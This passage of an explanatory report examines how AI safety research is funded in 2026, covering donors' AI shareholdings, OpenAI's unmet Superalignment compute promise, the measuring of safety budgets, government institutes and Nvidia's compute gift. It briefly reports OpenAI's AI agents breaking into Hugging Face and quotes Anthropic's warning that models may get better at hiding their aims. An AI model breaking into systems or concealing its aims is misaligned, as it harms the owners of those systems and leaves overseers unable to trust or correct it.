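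A hedge can also pay out too late. Safety research takes time, so a donor whose shares rise sharply shortly before AI becomes extremely dangerous may have little chance to spend the profit usefully.

### Independence from AI companies

Owning AI shares also gives a donor a financial interest in what grantees recommend. A law that delayed new models, for example, might make the public safer but reduce the value of the donor's shares. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Her main example is Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

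Coefficient has tried to limit such conflicts. In October 2026 it announced that it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would by default keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will immediately donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, but the charity does not expect any cash from them for some time.

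The policy covers shares that Coefficient obtains by funding companies. It does not remove the interest in AI that Moskovitz and Tuna have through their older investments. A funder may also want a company it supported to succeed for the sake of its own reputation.

The malaria charity itself creates a weaker financial link, because Coefficient has supported it for 15 years and could give it less of its own money if the donated shares became valuable. This probably matters little at present, because the charity says it could use another $4–5 billion over six years.

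Under this policy, Coefficient also gives up mission hedging on these investments. If rapid AI progress makes a company it funds extremely profitable, its gains from the investment will go to malaria prevention. Coefficient has chosen greater independence over more money for safety in that outcome.

The Astralis Foundation is stricter about its funding sources. It refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. According to Manifund, it has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant. It had raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August, so a funder can reach a substantial size under these rules, though this is a small fraction of Coefficient's budget. Astralis's donors may still lose money in an AI crash, because most broad share funds contain large AI companies.

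Owning AI shares does not necessarily make a donor oppose regulation. Tallinn's priorities at the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could reduce the profits of companies like Anthropic. These priorities are some evidence against a simple conflict of interest. Projects that never got a grant are harder to detect, as are researchers who avoided a subject for fear of a donor's reaction.

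The OpenAI Foundation's conflict is harder to avoid. The foundation appoints OpenAI's board, holds most of its wealth in OpenAI shares, and plans to fund research on the safety of AI models. A study that found serious faults in OpenAI's models could reduce the value of those shares. The foundation also has no public application process for safety work, so outsiders cannot easily tell what it has turned down.

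### Whether money still limits the field

Safety funders have $1.85 billion to give away in 2026, and they may run out of people and good projects before they run out of money. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year to employ, including office space and computing, that sum would pay for about 6,200 people for a year, more than the 5,300 Anthropic employed when it went public. The field cannot train and manage that many new researchers in a year, though it could spend heavily on computing without hiring many people.

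Funders are short of staff too. Manifund's estimates suggest that the 13 funders have about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, or one for every $13 million of grants in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation had named only three people on its AI resilience team. Grants from Coefficient's AI fund rose from an average of $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in 2026, even excluding the $160 million for Resolution. Larger grants let a small staff spend more, but they favour organisations that already know how to manage a large budget.

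In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind to find people to start organisations. It offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million, depending on how developed their organisation is. Funders seldom advertise for new organisations if they have enough strong applications, so Coefficient probably has too few.

Many small projects still cannot get money. The fund grantmaking.ai received 581 applications in 2026 and had $1 million to give. Its reviewers endorsed 91 projects, and it funded 33 of them at an average of about $30,000 each. Funding the other 58 at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million, or 0.1% of what the larger funders expected to give that year.

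New programmes may fill part of this gap. BlueDot had made almost 1,300 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,000 each, and decisions in its fastest programme take about five days. But the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed administrative difficulties with grants to individuals and grants for policy work.

Even if a fall in AI shares halved the field's expected grants for 2026, the total would still be more than 60% above the 2025 level, and funders could cut their least promising grants first.

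The harm to particular organisations could be much greater. BlueDot grew from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to employ about 50 within a year. A group that hires this fast would have to lay people off if its funding fell back to an earlier level, even one that was once enough. The organisations most at risk in a crash would be those that had grown fastest on grants they expected funders to renew.

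## Safety work paid for by AI companies and governments

AI companies and governments also pay for safety work, and neither has to sell shares to do it. If donors cut their grants in a crash, these two sources might keep total safety funding steady. There is little reason to count on companies, judging by OpenAI, whose best-known safety team ran short of computing power during a boom. Government budgets for safety work depend less on the market, but they are much smaller than private grants.

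### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. The team planned to build an AI system that could do safety research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing to scale up its work, so the plan could not succeed without a large supply of chips.

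OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024. Six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI divided its computing power among teams every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. The six spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not comment, but Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, also wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A later New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

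OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year. The promise covered only the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. The table assumes that OpenAI began with 100 units of computing a year and tripled its total every year.

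| Year | Total computing | Share if the team gets 20 units a year | Share if the team gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The team would get 2% of OpenAI's computing over the four years on the generous reading of the promise and 0.5% on the other. One of Kahn's sources said another possibility was that the team would get 1% or 2% for three years and most of the promised computing in the fourth. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team. The refused requests are better evidence of the work's low priority.

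Microsoft had agreed in January 2023 to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI, so a shortage of money does not explain the refusals. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and lost his influence once Altman returned. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

The AI boom may have made it harder for safety researchers to get chips. When demand for AI is high, a company can use almost any chip to serve paying customers or train its next product, so each chip it gives to safety researchers costs it more in lost sales. A crash would leave some chips idle and cheaper to lend to these researchers, but the company might then be unable to pay their salaries.

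Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining staff, about 25 people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had left by August, including John Schulman, another co-founder. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

### What counts as safety spending

When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, Bloomberg reported that the company was folding the team's work into its broader research (cited in Goldman, 2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would emphasize testing models in development over theories about how to make future models safe. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw a case for the change but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

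A reorganisation like this can make the size of a safety team useless as a measure of how much safety work a company does. If 25 safety researchers join a general research department, the official safety headcount falls to zero even if they all continue the same projects, and it stays at zero if a manager gradually moves them to product work.

The same work can also have several purposes. Training a model not to invent facts makes it safer and easier to sell. A system that stops AI agents from using stolen passwords protects customers, and a company might count it as security spending. Suppose a company spends $50 million on controlling future AI systems, $150 million on improving its models' behaviour, $100 million on detecting misuse and $200 million on security. It could reasonably report a safety budget of $50 million, $500 million or several figures in between.

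OpenAI's 2023 promise used a narrow definition that excluded its work on the safety of existing models such as ChatGPT. Altman was much vaguer when he told the New Yorker that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," when the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

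The evidence on OpenAI since then is mixed. *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, from the small website Intelligibberish, reports that in February 2026 the company dissolved its Mission Alignment team after 16 months. The team's six members were responsible for turning safety principles into daily practice. But in August, according to a headline on Fortune's *OpenAI* page, OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks and introduced new security procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

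A pause in training may cost far more than a safety team, yet it would not appear in a safety budget. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure is nearly $10 billion a quarter. If a company with that bill used half its computing for training and left that half idle for two weeks, it would waste about $770 million, more than all the funders in Manifund's count gave to AI safety in 2025. The cost would be lower if the company used the idle chips to serve customers.

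In August 2024, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that its main team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. The team had nearly doubled in less than two years. Google's advertising profits pay for much of this work, so the team is less exposed to a fall in AI investment than OpenAI's researchers are. But the growth rates do not show how much computing power the team received or whether it could delay a product.

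AI systems are making staff numbers an even less informative measure of safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's prospectus as stating that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A company could therefore employ fewer safety researchers without doing less safety research. Anthropic also warns that badly behaved models could undermine this work, and that it may become less able to measure how safe its models are as they get better at hiding their aims.

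### Reasons to cut safety work and reasons to keep it

Long-term safety research is tempting to cut because it may not bring in sales for years. A company that will run out of cash within a year gains little from preventing an accident in 2030. Work that customers notice, such as stopping an agent from deleting their files, is much harder to cut.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has a legal duty to weigh other people's interests against profit. This duty gives it more protection from shareholders than most companies have. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with the sale of Twitter. Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other effects of the sale.

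Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when that benefit "becomes costly". The few public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are too small to be much of a guide.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Many of those employees own shares, so a crash would reduce their wealth just as the company was deciding what to cut. He also reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow its AI development unless the rest of the industry does too. Evaluators are relatively cheap, but the company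 could lose its customers if it slowed down alone.

AI companies can win customers by being cautious, since a bank or hospital is unlikely to buy an AI agent that might leak its records. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand, but adds that investors should watch whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what the company earns from its best models.

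Other customers punish AI companies for caution. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump announced that he had ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, and that the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Courts have since disagreed about whether the designation is lawful. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. Kreps also wonders whether competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions will make American companies rethink their own restrictions.

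Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, is another reason to keep spending on safety, but it weakens as a company loses value. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so without insurance the most a safety programme can save it is:

**Value to the company = fall in the chance of an accident × the smaller of the harm and the company's worth**

Suppose a safety programme lowers the yearly chance of an accident that would cause $500 billion of harm by one percentage point. The programme is worth $5 billion a year to a company valued at $1.5 trillion. If a crash cuts the company's value to $100 billion, the programme is worth only $1 billion a year to it, because the company can't lose more than it has, even though the danger to everyone else is the same. If the programme costs $2 billion a year, the company would keep it before the crash and might drop it afterwards. Economists call this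 the judgment-proof problem.

Insurance might help, because an insurer could demand safety measures or charge careless companies more. But Anthropic warns that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. Regulators can partly make up for this by requiring safety work no matter how much a company is worth. Such rules would protect testing and reporting better than they would protect open-ended research, because an inspector can check whether a test took place.

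By late 2026, Anthropic had raised enough money that it was unlikely to need such cuts soon. OpenAI was still making large losses and struggling to raise money, so it would have to consider cuts sooner.

### Government budgets

Britain has the better-funded of the two main government bodies that test advanced AI models. Its AI Security Institute, which also pays for research, began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. By 2025 it had about £66 million a year (roughly $89 million). The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress gave it up to $10 million in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute.

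The two countries also set their budgets differently. The British Treasury holds a spending review every few years. In June 2025 it set each department's day-to-day budget up to March 2029 and its investment budget up to March 2030. The science and technology department then decides how much the institute gets. A fall in AI shares would not change these plans, though ministers could move money to other programmes or reopen the plans in an emergency.

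Congress sets the American centre's budget one year at a time. If legislators miss the October 1 deadline, they usually pass a temporary measure that keeps most spending at the previous year's level. This can make it hard for the centre to promise a researcher several years of work, even during an AI investment boom.

Politics has affected both bodies more visibly than the market has. In 2025, while AI investment was rising quickly, each government removed the word "safety" from its institute's name and gave more weight to national security. A new government could make larger changes in either direction.

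Public money may buy more safety research during a crash. Governments usually cannot match what AI companies pay, and the gap grows when those companies' shares are rising. If the companies laid off researchers, a public institute with an unchanged budget could hire people who would have turned it down a year earlier. But inflation of 3% a year would cut the buying power of a fixed £66 million budget by about 8% in three years.

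The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. It started with £15 million in July 2025 and has since grown to more than £27 million, enough to employ about 120 researchers for one year at $300,000 each. The money is for particular grants, so it will run out unless the project's backers add more.

Those backers include some of the companies whose models the institute tests. Manifund lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and other donors. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. That is less than two hours of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it could easily afford to give as much again, but a company looking for savings might drop a voluntary gift before laying off its own staff. The fund is therefore less protected from a crash than the institute's core budget.

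OpenAI also points out that independent researchers often lack the computing power and access to advanced models that companies have. More government grants could not fully replace research inside AI companies unless the grants provided both.

Governments would also struggle to replace lost donations. If private funders gave only half of the roughly $1.85 billion they expected to give in 2026, the shortfall would be about ten times the British institute's yearly budget.

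### Nvidia's gift of computing

On October 14, 2026, Nvidia promised computing worth $250 million over five years to researchers in Britain who study the safety of AI agents. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the researchers will receive computing capacity through British cloud companies instead of grant payments. Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) lists Oxford, University College London and Imperial College among the beneficiaries, but says Nvidia had not yet explained how it would divide the computing. According to trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026), the promise also supports the AI Security Institute.

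On paper, the gift is worth $50 million a year, more than half of the institute's annual budget. A fall in chip rents would increase the computing it provides if Nvidia promised a fixed dollar value, but not if it promised a fixed number of chips. At $2 an hour per chip, $50 million pays for about 2,850 chips running all year.

| Rent per chip-hour | Chips that $50 million a year provides | Yearly value of a fixed 2,850 chips |
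|---|---|---|
| $3 | 1,900 | $75 million |
| $2 | 2,850 | $50 million |
| $1 | 5,700 | $25 million |

If Nvidia has promised a dollar value, a crash that halved chip rents would double the computing available to British safety researchers, while donations of AI shares would lose value. If Nvidia has promised particular chips, researchers would keep the same computing after a crash, but the chips would age. If rents for older chips fell by 18% a year, as in the earlier example of chips that improve every 18 months, the promised chips would rent for 45% as much in the fifth year as in the first.

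The stated value of Nvidia's gift also depends on which prices the company used to calculate it. Large customers often pay less than the list price. If they pay half, $250 million in cash would have bought researchers twice as much computing at that price as a gift worth $250 million at list prices.

Nvidia may benefit from the gift too, because the cloud companies that supply the computing may need to buy more of its chips, and students who learn on those chips may prefer them later. Nvidia also has a reputation to protect. trend.at notes that cyberattacks by AI agents had kept AI's dangers in the news for months, and quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that AI's capabilities and its safety must improve together.

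Soon after Nvidia made the promise, Huang resigned and returned within six weeks, and the company's shares fell by 25% in November. Nvidia could still afford $50 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of its sales in a single quarter of 2026. A new chief executive with other priorities would threaten a five-year promise more than a lower share price would.

However, a university with thousands of donated chips still needs money to pay the people who design the experiments. If a crash cut the grants that fund their salaries, some of the chips would go unused.
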